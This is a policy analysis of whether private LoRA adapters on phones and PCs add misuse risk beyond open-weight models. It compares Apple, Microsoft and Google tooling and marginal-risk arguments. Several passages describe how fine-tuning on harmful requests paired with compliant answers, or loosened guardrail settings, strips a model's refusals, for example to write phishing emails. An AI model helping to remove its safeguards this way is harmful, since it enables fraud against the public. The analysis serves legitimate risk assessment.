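# Does private fine-tuning of closed on-device models add risk when open models can be fine-tuned freely?

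## Private adapters, open weights and the meaning of marginal risk

Many phones and personal computers now have a built-in language model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) calls such models a standard component of mobile operating systems; iOS and Android both include one. The model runs on the owner's hardware rather than in a data centre. The platform maker is the company that ships the model with the operating system, such as Apple, Microsoft or Google. If the platform maker does not publish the model for free use, it is a closed on-device model.

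The models on phones today do not learn from what their owners write. Researchers are working on that, mostly by training a small add-on, called an adapter, on the device itself. A private adapter is one trained on a person's own data that the platform maker cannot examine. It could teach the model its owner's tone, vocabulary and routines. It could also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and nobody else could notice. But anyone can already download and retrain capable open models, and no company watches what people do with them. People disagree about whether private adapters add significant risk when such models exist.

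### Weights, refusals and who holds the model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides this process into stages. During pre-training, the model learns language and general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. During post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by using demonstrations of good answers or rewarding outputs that human annotators rate highly. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email.

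A model's refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behaviour, so further training can change them. Refusal loss is a fall, after further training, in how often a model declines harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that harmless datasets sometimes erode it too. They also point out that a capability the model never learned cannot come back later. Refusal training does not offer this protection because it happens after pre-training and leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

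Refusals can change even when nobody trains the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compressing them, as a phone maker might do to save memory. When the weights of Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, were stored at 4-bit precision, the model answered 10 prompts that the original had refused and refused 12 that the original had answered. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 2 and 4. The test was crude, because it counted any reply containing a word such as "sorry" or "illegal" as a refusal. It also involved compression rather than fine-tuning, but the result suggests that refusal depends on the weights as a whole, and not on a separate part that stays fixed when the rest changes.

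Developers often add a system filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers. An adapter does not change this filter, so a closed on-device model can stop refusing harmful requests and still have some protection, provided the owner cannot bypass the filter.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Publication is irreversible because copies remain on private machines even if the developer withdraws the original. The *International AI Safety Report* describes levels of access ranging from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to free download. A closed on-device model doesn't fit neatly into these levels. Its weights are stored on every customer's device, unlike those of most closed models, but the platform maker has not released them for people to study, modify and share. The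 platform maker can also replace the model for everyone with the next system update, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

### How an adapter changes a model

Retraining all the weights of a model takes several times the memory needed to run it, because the training software keeps extra values for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction beside them. For a single weight matrix W in the model, the adapted matrix is

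W' = W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, then at rank 16 the matrix B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. Their product is again 4096 by 4096, so it can be added to W entry by entry. Only B and A receive training.

A full 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in an adapter as its rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. At rank 16, that is 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. A model has many such matrices, and whoever trains the adapter decides which of them to adapt. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on some of the matrices and cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

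The 0.8% figure does not limit how far behaviour can move, because the product BA can alter every one of the 16.8 million entries in W. The low rank restricts the pattern of the changes, not their number or size. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original, and how far it then departs depends on the data and the number of training steps. Subtracting BA, or not loading the adapter, restores the original model with its refusals intact. The platform maker's own model never changes, because the changes are stored in a small separate file that the owner holds.

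Small files and modest memory needs bring training within reach of a phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* describes learning from one user's history as a light job by server standards, with a few thousand training steps over a few hundred records. Its method fits this into a phone's memory by using LoRA, storing the frozen weights at lower precision, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, moved the heaviest multiplications onto the chip that phones already use to run the model, and tested the method on two Qualcomm platforms. These are research systems, while training on a personal computer is further along. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page describes LoRA training for the company's own closed on-device model on a developer's machine.

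### What a developer could inspect

Inspection means that the platform maker examines an adapter's training data, weights or outputs. The training data might contain a few hundred harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies with it. The weights are harder to read, but if the company has the adapter file, it can load it and run its own test prompts on the model. The outputs show what the adapted model writes for its owner, including in situations that no test covered.

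A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can inspect the uploaded training file and the finished model, and can monitor the model's answers because they pass through its interface. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent as an auditor under those conditions. The agent received the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training file, investigated them with the tools it was given, and returned a risk score from 0 to 10. The audited models included eight that the researchers had fine-tuned for harmful ends, copying attacks from the literature, and five harmless ones.

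When the same fine-tuning happens on the owner's device, the platform maker may be unable to see any of those materials. The training data are the owner's own messages and notes, and the reason to train on the device is to keep them there. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) argues for adapting models on the phone so that raw personal data stay unexposed. The adapter computed from those data need never leave the device either, and the outputs appear on the owner's screen. The platform maker could still build in a check, such as a test that the phone runs by itself before loading a new adapter, so this lack of visibility is partly a design choice. Without such a check, the company knows no more about a given adapter than the publisher of an open-weight model knows about a stranger's modified copy.

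### Marginal risk and its baselines

Risk, in the safety standards that engineers use, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The absolute risk of a product is the whole of that amount. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the product − risk in a stated baseline without it

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the marginal-risk approach generally sensible, partly because a difference is easier to measure than a total. Other industries also use it. European transport regulators, for example, ask that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The difference should be measured in absolute terms, though. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

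AI developers do not agree on a baseline for marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that they compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) even allows hypothetical baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a dispute over whether a baseline should include the riskiest models already available.

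For private adapters, three baselines matter:

- **No personalization.** The closed on-device model stays as the platform maker shipped it, and the owner can only type prompts.
- **Inspected personalization.** The owner can train an adapter, but the platform maker can examine the data, the weights or the outputs.
- **Open-weight fine-tuning.** The same person downloads an open-weight model and trains that instead.

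Someone who wants a model that never refuses could collect examples of obliging answers and train a private adapter on them overnight. Suppose this has a 90% chance of success (all the figures here are invented). If the phone offered no personalization, the person would have to trick the shipped model with clever wording, which might work 10% of the time, so the private adapter would add 80 percentage points. If the platform maker inspected adapters, it would probably catch a training file full of harmful requests, but not always. With a 40% chance of getting past inspection, the private adapter would add 50 points. If the person would otherwise have downloaded an open-weight model and stripped out its refusals, with an 88% chance of success, the private adapter would add 2 points. These results differ only because the alternative to the private adapter differs. The added risk could even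 be negative if the phone's model were weaker than the open-weight one and its convenience kept the person from using the stronger model.

The marginal risk is small only if people who misuse private adapters would otherwise have fine-tuned an open-weight model; it is not enough that they could have. The substitution rate is the share of people who would have got the same harmful result from an open-weight model anyway. If 1,000 people get such a result through private adapters and the substitution rate is 95%, the adapters account for 50 extra cases. At 50%, they account for 500. Williams and colleagues doubt that substitution is automatic even for bad actors, who may not know that a riskier model exists or may find it awkward to switch, especially from a closed model to an open one. The open-weight baseline also poorly describes an owner who only wanted help with emails and removed the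 model's refusals by accident, since that person would not have fine-tuned another model.

### Where the arguments come from

Very little has been written on this exact comparison. Li and colleagues come close, since they list changed refusal behaviour among the dangers of adapters on phones and other local devices. But they propose to track "security drift", the difference between a model before and after alteration. This measure in effect uses the no-personalization baseline, so it does not show what an open-weight model would have supplied anyway.

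Most of the positions come from two related debates and need some adjustment to apply to private adapters. One debate is about the risk of open-weight releases, often with closed models as the baseline. For private adapters, the closed model's risk is in question and open models are the baseline. Tse and colleagues write that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The same reasoning extends naturally to a phone's model, but they were writing about open models near the frontier of capability, and a model small enough for a phone is generally not near it. The open-weight debate is also unsettled, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

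The other debate is about competitors. Several AI companies have safety policies that allow them to relax their own safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A platform maker that cites open-weight models to defend uninspected adapters reasons in much the same way, so the objections to those policies are relevant to it too. Williams and colleagues direct their objections at companies that would weaken safeguards on models they run themselves. A platform maker would instead give its customers the means to weaken the safeguards, and it might never learn which customers had done so.

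## What Apple, Microsoft and Google have let people train

Apple and Microsoft have both let outsiders train adapters for a closed on-device model. Google announced something similar in 2023, but its current documentation describes no way to do it. All three companies intended this for app developers, not for the people who own the phones and PCs. A developer usually trains an adapter to make the model do one job reliably, such as answering in a fixed format, and then sends it to everyone who uses the app.

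### Apple's toolkit and its withdrawal

Other companies' apps can use the language model on an iPhone or Mac through Apple's Foundation Models framework, a programming interface. In 2025 Apple released a toolkit for training adapters to use with the framework. Training needs a working copy of the frozen weights, so Apple included the base model's files in the download. Developers could train adapters on their own Mac or on a Linux machine with a graphics processor, so Apple's closed model could run on hardware Apple had not made. The model was still not open-weight, because the files came with conditions and were available only to members of Apple's developer programme, any of whom could get them by accepting the terms.

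The developer prepared a list of prompts with the answers the model should give, and a script trained the adapter on them. A second script loaded the model with the adapter so the developer could test them together. A third packed the adapter into a file of about 160 megabytes for use in an app. All of this happened on the developer's machine, and no step sent the data or the adapter to Apple. Someone who only wanted text from an altered model could have stopped at the second script, without putting the adapter on a phone. Apple mentions no filter on the model's output in its instructions for that script.

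Apple's control began when a developer wanted to release an app and had to request an entitlement, a permission that unlocks a restricted feature. Developers could train adapters and test them on their own phones without one. In a forum thread called *Adapter Problem*, a developer describes an adapter that ran on a real device from a local file but failed to load through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing trial versions of apps. This developer had chosen to let Apple host the adapter for download, which gave Apple a copy of its weights. Apple could have tested such copies, but it describes no such tests on its toolkit page. There, it tells developers to evaluate their adapters for safety and leaves the method to them.

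Each adapter also worked with only one version of the base model. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, the reference page for the model, lists three versions so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. When the model changed, developers had to retrain their adapters. An update could therefore disable an adapter with weakened refusals without anyone having to find it.

In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum, in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, whether a toolkit for version 27 was coming. Apple's staff replied that the company no longer supports adapters as of that version. The toolkit page now has a note that the last release does not work with version 27. Neither the reply nor the note gives a reason or mentions safety.

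In the same month, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026), Apple also began letting developers use the framework with any language model, whether it runs on a server or on the device. Someone who wants a customized model in an iPhone app can therefore fine-tune an open-weight model and run it through the interface that once accepted adapters for Apple's own model.

### How Apple's filter worked with adapters

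Apple's system filter, which it calls "guardrails", checks both the model's input and its output. In version 26, the command that loaded an adapter also accepted a guardrail setting, so loading an adapter did not by itself remove the filter.

Developers could loosen it, however. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, they complained that the filter rejected news stories about deaths, camping questions about purifying water and, in one trial version, a question about the capital of France. Apple's staff suggested a permissive setting that turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarizing an article, but warned that the model itself might still refuse. In August 2026, a developer reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that even with this setting, the filter blocked a request for structured information about the snooker player Judd Trump.

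With the guardrails off, the model's own refusals are the main protection left, and training an adapter can remove them. The command for loading an adapter took the same kind of guardrail setting as a model without one, so a developer could apparently have used an adapter with the guardrails off. Apple's description of the guardrails doesn't distinguish between the base model and an adapted one.

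### Microsoft's cloud training for Phi Silica

Microsoft's closed on-device model, Phi Silica, runs on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a special AI chip. Microsoft (2025) announced adapter support at its Build conference. One of the first adapters, made by Microsoft itself, improved the model's quiz questions in an education app.

Outside developers train their Phi Silica adapters on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* describes the steps. Developers write a file of example conversations and start a training job, which usually takes less than an hour. They then download the adapter and load it on a PC. They can test it without writing an app by selecting the adapter file in Microsoft's AI Dev Gallery, typing a prompt and comparing the answers with and without the adapter.

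The training happens on Azure, but the guide states that the training data are not available to Microsoft. It does not explain whether a technical barrier or a company rule prevents access. If it is a rule, Microsoft could change it and start scanning training files for harmful examples.

Microsoft leaves it to customers to choose their data carefully, test the adapted model on varied inputs and monitor its output. Its guide warns that a fine-tuned model can pick up stereotypes from its data, lose general knowledge, repeat personal information or become harder to explain. The guide does not list the risk that the model will stop refusing harmful requests, which even an adapter trained for a harmless task could cause.

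Until 2026, adapter loading was an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting* explained that the experimental versions needed no access token, but that apps with such features could not appear in the Microsoft Store. Developers could therefore test adapters freely on their own machines but could not use the store to publish apps that relied on them, an arrangement close to Apple's.

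Apps now need special authorization to use Phi Silica, a limit Microsoft has enforced since 29 April, according to its *Windows App SDK 2.0 release notes* (2026). On 21 May, only weeks before Apple's staff confirmed that Apple's adapters were ending, Microsoft made adapter loading a regular feature by moving it into the stable version. It suggested finance, medicine and education as uses. The authorization covers an app's use of Phi Silica in general, and neither the release notes nor the training guide describes a review of individual adapters.

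Updates may limit how long a Phi Silica adapter works, too. Windows installs new versions of the model automatically, such as the August release in Microsoft's *KB5124890* (2026), and the stable interface includes an error code for an adapter that is incompatible with the model.

### What Microsoft's filter catches

Phi Silica's system filter checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can set the strictness for each category, but they cannot turn the filter off completely. Microsoft says it blocks high-risk content even at the loosest setting. The exact limit is less clear, because a 2025 Microsoft guide lists content at severity level 3 both as blocked and as allowed by default.

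An app passes its filter settings to the model in the same set of options as the adapter, so the filter still works when an adapter is present. But the developer who trained the adapter also decides how strict the filter is, within Microsoft's fixed limit.

The filter protects against some kinds of refusal loss. It would probably stop a graphic threat written by an adapted model. But a model that had lost its refusals could presumably write a phishing email without triggering the filter, since the email need not contain hate, sex, violence or self-harm. The same is true of other kinds of fraud and much malicious code.

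### Google's adapters for Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano is Google's closed on-device model for Android. Apps reach it through AICore, a system service that stores and updates the model and runs safety checks. When Google introduced the service, Burke (2023) wrote in *A New Foundation for AI on Android* that app developers could use their own training data to create adapters for AICore to load. Google repeated the offer in early documentation, written when only the Pixel 8 Pro and Samsung's S24 phones had the model.

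The offer has since disappeared. Google's current documentation page for the model, *Gemini Nano*, mentions adapters only as a component inside AICore, alongside the model and the safety features. Developers can write prompts, ask for structured answers and build agents, but the page lists no way to load an adapter. According to *Send custom requests with Gemini Nano direct model access*, an app can send its own prompts to the base model or use ready-made functions such as summarizing and proofreading, which come with fixed adapters from Google. It is unclear whether any outside developer ever released an app with its own Gemini Nano adapter.

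Google's Chrome browser can run Gemini Nano on desktop computers. In 2024 Google said it might offer websites an interface for fine-tuning the model. However, Google itself trained the adapter behind Chrome's summarizing tool, as Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* describes.

Because Google trains the adapters, it has the data and the weights and can test the result before release. On Android, Google (2025) evaluates each function in every supported language, using human raters and other language models, and then decides whether the function needs an adapter. Google (2025) also lists "safety-aware" adapter training among its protections, along with filters on prompts and answers, so an adapter can evidently help preserve a model's safeguards as well as weaken them.

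Google does not see how the model behaves in daily use, because AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. This is a modest gap when Google has tested the adapters itself. If Google let device owners load their own adapters, the same privacy design would hide from it all output produced with them.

Developers who need more than prompts can use an open-weight model instead. *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026) points those with highly specialized needs to LiteRT-LM, Google software that lets an app run its own fine-tuned model. One candidate is Gemma 4, Google's open model family. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) explains that Gemma 4 is the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, though the closed version has extra performance optimizations. A person who cannot train an adapter for Gemini Nano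 4 can still download Gemma 4 and train that, without AICore's filter.

### How close these tools come to private training

The three companies gave outsiders different amounts of freedom:

| | Apple, version 26 | Microsoft, Phi Silica | Google, Gemini Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains | App developers | App developers | Google |
| Where | The developer's own machine | Azure | Within Google |
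| Who can see the training data | The developer | The developer; Microsoft says it has no access | Google |
| Who approves release | Apple, by granting an entitlement | Microsoft, by authorizing apps to use Phi Silica | Google |
| System filter | Guardrails with a permissive setting | Adjustable filter with a fixed upper limit | Filters on prompts and answers |
| Outside adapters in late 2026 | Unsupported from version 27 | Supported | No documented way to load them |

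On current systems, then, Apple and Google offer outsiders no personalization through adapters. Microsoft does, without any documented inspection of the adapters themselves.

An adapter in a published app reaches many people, so a bad one could do more harm than a private adapter, which may have a single user. But any of those people could notice the problem and complain. Developers also tend to train on examples made for a particular task, while an owner might train on personal messages, which could contain almost anything. So even a good safety record among published apps would be weak evidence of how often ordinary owners would end up with a model that refuses harmful requests less reliably.

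Apple's toolkit came closest to private training, falling short only because it required a developer account and some skill with Python. *Training Custom Adapters* describes how one person trained a first adapter on a MacBook Air in about 69 minutes, using the toolkit's sample theatre scripts, after which the model could write scenes in the correct format. The same person could have trained it on private emails, or on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Apple would have received neither the data nor the finished adapter, which would have run on the person's own devices without an entitlement. Apple has closed this route with version 27.

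Microsoft's route is still available, and its last step takes less technical skill because AI Dev Gallery can load the file. But the owner would first have to upload their messages to Azure and rely on Microsoft's assurance of privacy. Most people would also be unwilling to set up a cloud subscription and format thousands of example conversations to get a better writing assistant.

A private fine-tuning product for ordinary device owners would collect the examples, train the adapter and load it with little more than a tap. Research systems that train on phones show that the training step is feasible, but the tools from Apple, Microsoft and Google do not offer all three steps. The risk of such a product is therefore still partly hypothetical and would depend heavily on its settings. Apple and Microsoft have let app developers loosen the system filter because a news app and a children's game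 need different limits. A platform maker would have to decide whether to give the same control to owners whose adapters it cannot examine.

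## The case that private adapters add little risk

A platform maker could decide that these settings hardly matter, because anyone who wants a language model without refusals or filters can download one. This view comes from the debate about open-weight releases. It is mainly about determined misusers, people who want harmful output and will work to get it. Applied to private adapters, it runs like this:

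1. A determined misuser can already download an open-weight model and train it until it stops refusing.
2. That model is about as capable as the one on the phone.
3. It has no system filter that the user cannot remove, and no company sees what it writes.
4. A determined misuser who cannot train a private adapter will therefore use the open-weight model and get the same result.
5. So closing the on-device route prevents little harm, and it takes personalization away from everyone else.

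People who want to misuse an open-weight model often don't have to train it themselves. Tse and colleagues sort these potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who don't modify the model to organizations with as much money and computing power as a developer. They point out that the groups help each other. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. With the phone's model, each owner would have to train an adapter or get one from somebody who had.

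It is well documented that filters on open image models don't last. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in 2022 with filters against sexual images, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* recounts that users easily got around them because they had the weights. A closed on-device model may have a filter that the device's owner cannot switch off, which gives someone who wants to misuse a model a reason to choose an open one.

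A ban on private adapters would also affect people who would not misuse them. The same paper lists benefits of open models that include adapting a model without sending sensitive data to its developer and letting more people decide what a model may say. Private adapters would give some of both benefits to people who will never install an open-weight model. If a ban would prevent hardly any misuse, even a modest benefit is enough to justify allowing private adapters.

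The argument is weakest at step 4, which assumes that misusers who can switch to an open model will do so. A determined misuser probably will, almost by definition. Someone with a passing impulse may not, so the substitution rate depends on how many people of each kind there are. Step 2 is a factual claim that a new phone model could make false.

### Testing the argument on fraudulent messages

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* offers a six-part framework for checking such claims one threat at a time. It is based on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built the framework for open-weight releases, so the baseline here has to change to a world that has open-weight models but no private adapters.

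Assessing the risk starts with identifying who poses the threat, what method they would use and what resources they have. For example, a lone fraudster with a recent phone might want emails that seem to come from a victim's employer. The phone's model refuses to write them, so the fraudster trains a private adapter on similar requests paired with compliant answers, and the model stops refusing.

These emails were already a risk. Fraudsters wrote them by hand long before language models existed, and an open-weight model can now write them too.

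Email services and operating systems already filter out phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them, and fraud is a crime however the text was produced. Because these defences act on the message or the offender, they should work as well against text from a phone's model as against text from an open-weight one.

The framework turns to marginal risk only after this. A fraudster who would otherwise have used an open-weight model gains little beyond a more convenient source of text. Writing may not be the fraudster's main expense either. In assessing a study of disinformation, the paper argues that spreading the content probably costs more than producing it, since propagandists must maintain accounts and avoid moderation. Fraudsters similarly have to deliver their messages and collect the money.

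The fifth part is how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Private adapters have an advantage over open-weight models here, because a platform maker can improve its system filter with an update. But fraud is hard to filter because a fake request from an employer looks much like a real one, and Microsoft's filter for Phi Silica has no category for fraud.

Finally, the analyst has to state the assumptions. The most important is that the fraudster would have used an open-weight model. Another is that the messages pass through a spam filter, which may not happen in an encrypted chat app.

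If these assumptions hold, private adapters add little to the risk of fraud by people determined to commit it. This conclusion rests on reasoning about fraudsters, not on observing them. The paper found similar gaps in research arguing that the risk is high. Of the seven earlier misuse studies it assessed with the framework, six were incomplete. One of the six, a 2023 study of personalized phishing emails, described the threat clearly but did not analyse how well email services already block such messages, or whether open models help anyone get past those defences. The gaps in these studies do not show that the risk is low.

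The framework also does not always lead to the conclusion that a new tool is harmless because an older one exists, as the paper's two fully worked examples show. For software that finds security flaws, the paper judges the marginal risk of open models to be low, partly because attackers already had automated tools and defenders can also use the new ones. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, it finds considerable marginal risk, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible. People could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared such a model, others without expertise could use it much more easily than Photoshop.

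Private adapters could add risk in the way the second example describes. Image models attracted people who had never learned Photoshop, and a product that let owners remove refusals with a few taps might attract people who would never have fine-tuned an open-weight model. The framework covers only known kinds of intentional misuse and does not weigh benefits against risks.

### Support from two policy documents

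In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, considered the related question of whether to restrict open-weight models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

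NTIA's *Background* chapter gives three conditions a risk had to meet for the agency to count it as marginal. Open weights had to affect the size of the risk. The risk had to be greater than that from other technology or from smaller models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights. Future releases also had to add to the risk from models already public, because nobody can recall those models.

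By this standard, private adapters would add very little risk. Models on phones usually have only a few billion weights, so NTIA would have treated their abilities as part of the baseline, and people can already download open-weight models of similar size. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, had urged this kind of comparison in a comment that NTIA quotes. It asked the agency to consider smaller models that carry similar risks but whose spread would be much harder to control.

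However, the size limit came from the definition in a 2023 executive order, not from a finding that small models are safe. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the limit among its own weaknesses, since newer small models can match older large ones. NTIA also warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist. It used marginal risk mainly to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

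The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in 2026 by the Chinese AI company Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, supports the argument more directly. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when a model only replicates what is easy to get elsewhere, and they match precautions to capability. Models that exceed the best closed ones need the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well below the frontier need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. A platform maker could reasonably place its phone model in the lighter category.

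The platform maker would still have some testing to do. The framework recommends judging an open-weight model by what a capable person could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by its behaviour on release. It also recommends new tests when a developer changes its post-training methods or the way it releases a model, and opening a closed model to private training seems to be that sort of change. The platform maker could train adapters that remove the refusals from its own model and from an open-weight model of similar size, then compare the two on harmful tasks. The result would show whether the phone's model offers a misuser anything extra, though not how many people would have used the open model. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons with existing tools.

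### Could private adapters lower the risk?

A stronger version of the argument is that private adapters would make people safer. Some people who now fine-tune open-weight models want privacy or a particular writing style and don't want to remove safeguards. If the phone's own model could give them this, they might use a filtered system instead. The platform maker could also withdraw the feature if misuse became common.

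The effect on misuse would depend on two groups. One consists of newcomers, who would get a harmful result from a private adapter but would never have used an open-weight model. The other consists of people who would have got such a result from an open-weight model but try the phone first, run into the filter and give up. The net change is

extra harmful cases = newcomers who succeed − people who are blocked and give up

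Suppose 10,000 people would have misused an open-weight model, and 1,000 of them try a private adapter instead (these figures are invented). The filter blocks 200 of them, and the other 800 succeed. Another 100 people, who would not otherwise have misused a model, also succeed with a private adapter. If all 200 blocked people give up, private adapters reduce the number of harmful cases by 100. If they all go back to an open-weight model, the number rises by 100. The substitution rate is about 89% either way, since 800 of the 900 people who succeed with a private adapter would have succeeded without it.

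The claim that adapters lower risk therefore depends on people giving up when the filter blocks them, while the substitution argument depends on people switching models when they meet an obstacle. Both can be true, but of different people. A determined misuser would go back to the open-weight model, so any reduction in misuse has to come from less determined people, who are also the most likely newcomers.

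Whether private adapters lower the risk in this way also depends on what the filter catches. A filter that detects violent threats might stop some of the people who want to write them, but if it doesn't detect fraud, it would not stop the fraudster with the phone.

Some switching to open models is plausible, because Apple and Google already give developers who cannot adapt the closed model an official way to use an open one. That open model may come without the platform maker's filter. It would be useful to know how many developers moved from Apple's adapters to open-weight models, although few app developers are likely to be misusers, and they may behave differently from phone owners.

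Williams and colleagues suspect that moving from a closed model to an open one is awkward, though their brief does not measure how often people switch. If they are right, a good private adapter might keep some people from leaving the phone's model. But the same difficulty would lower the substitution rate, because fewer of the people who misuse private adapters would otherwise have used an open model.

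### Companies that use the same reasoning

Some AI companies have already written a form of the substitution argument into their safety policies. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, had found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks considered their risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among the six, while Apple is not one of the thirteen. These frameworks deal with severe harm from the most advanced models, so they would not normally determine whether a phone owner may train an adapter.

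*Updating our Preparedness Framework* contains the most explicit clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

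That text dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified a new model under it. The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company restructured the policy in February 2026, and the clause does not appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

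Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case for their safety. Its commitments therefore still depend partly on other companies, as they did under the old clause, which allowed weaker safeguards when a rival was careless.

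Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A platform maker could similarly argue that if it withheld private adapters, owners would turn to less careful suppliers. It would need evidence that they do.

As of October 2025, the other four companies' policies were less specific about when safeguards may change. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and tools. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

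Meta's test is the strictest about causation. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Hardly any private adapter would meet that test, since another model could usually take its place. For the same reason, almost no model in a group of similar models would meet it, however much harm the group made possible.

European rules are less settled. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when they assess security risks. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do so for safety risks, which are more relevant to adapters that weaken refusals.

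OpenAI's conditions would be a fairly demanding standard for a platform maker. The platform maker could argue that its product remained more protective than an open-weight model if it kept a filter that owners could not disable, but it would have trouble making that claim if they could turn the filter off.

### When total risk would stay the same

Williams and colleagues reply that weaker safeguards leave the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. They name three for misuse, and they assume throughout that the models are equally capable. Some of their objections are weaker when the comparison is between a private adapter and an open-weight model rather than between two competitors, but others are just as strong.

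One objection is that a company may know little about a competitor's closed model and may underestimate its safeguards. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because the platform maker can download the weights and test them. Judging its own product is harder, because it cannot examine the private adapters that people make.

The first condition is that bad actors know about the riskier alternative. Williams and colleagues call this questionable. GitHub, which hosts software projects, made a related point in a comment quoted by NTIA, where it said that even material anyone can find online is obscure by default. The condition likely holds for determined misusers, who will probably find a model without refusals if they search for one. But if instructions for removing a phone model's refusals spread on social media, they would reach people who had never heard of open-weight models,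 and for many of them the condition would likely fail.

Bad actors must also be able to switch easily to open-weight models. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but mention two possible obstacles: computing requirements and the difficulty of fitting a model into other software. Neither is much of an obstacle for someone with a suitable computer and some experience. But a person who owns only a phone may find a built-in training button much easier to use than an open-weight model. A platform maker therefore could not assume that all its customers would find switching easy, especially if its main selling point were convenience.

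For misuse, the argument also requires that combining two risky models brings no extra benefit. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely in general, because models can have different strengths, but it is more plausible here. Someone who already has an unrestricted open-weight model could use it to write training examples for a private adapter, but would gain little from the adapter unless the phone's model did something better. The open-weight model can also learn from the same personal data. If the phone's model did do something better, the two together might be more useful than either alone, and they would no longer be equally capable in the way the argument requires.

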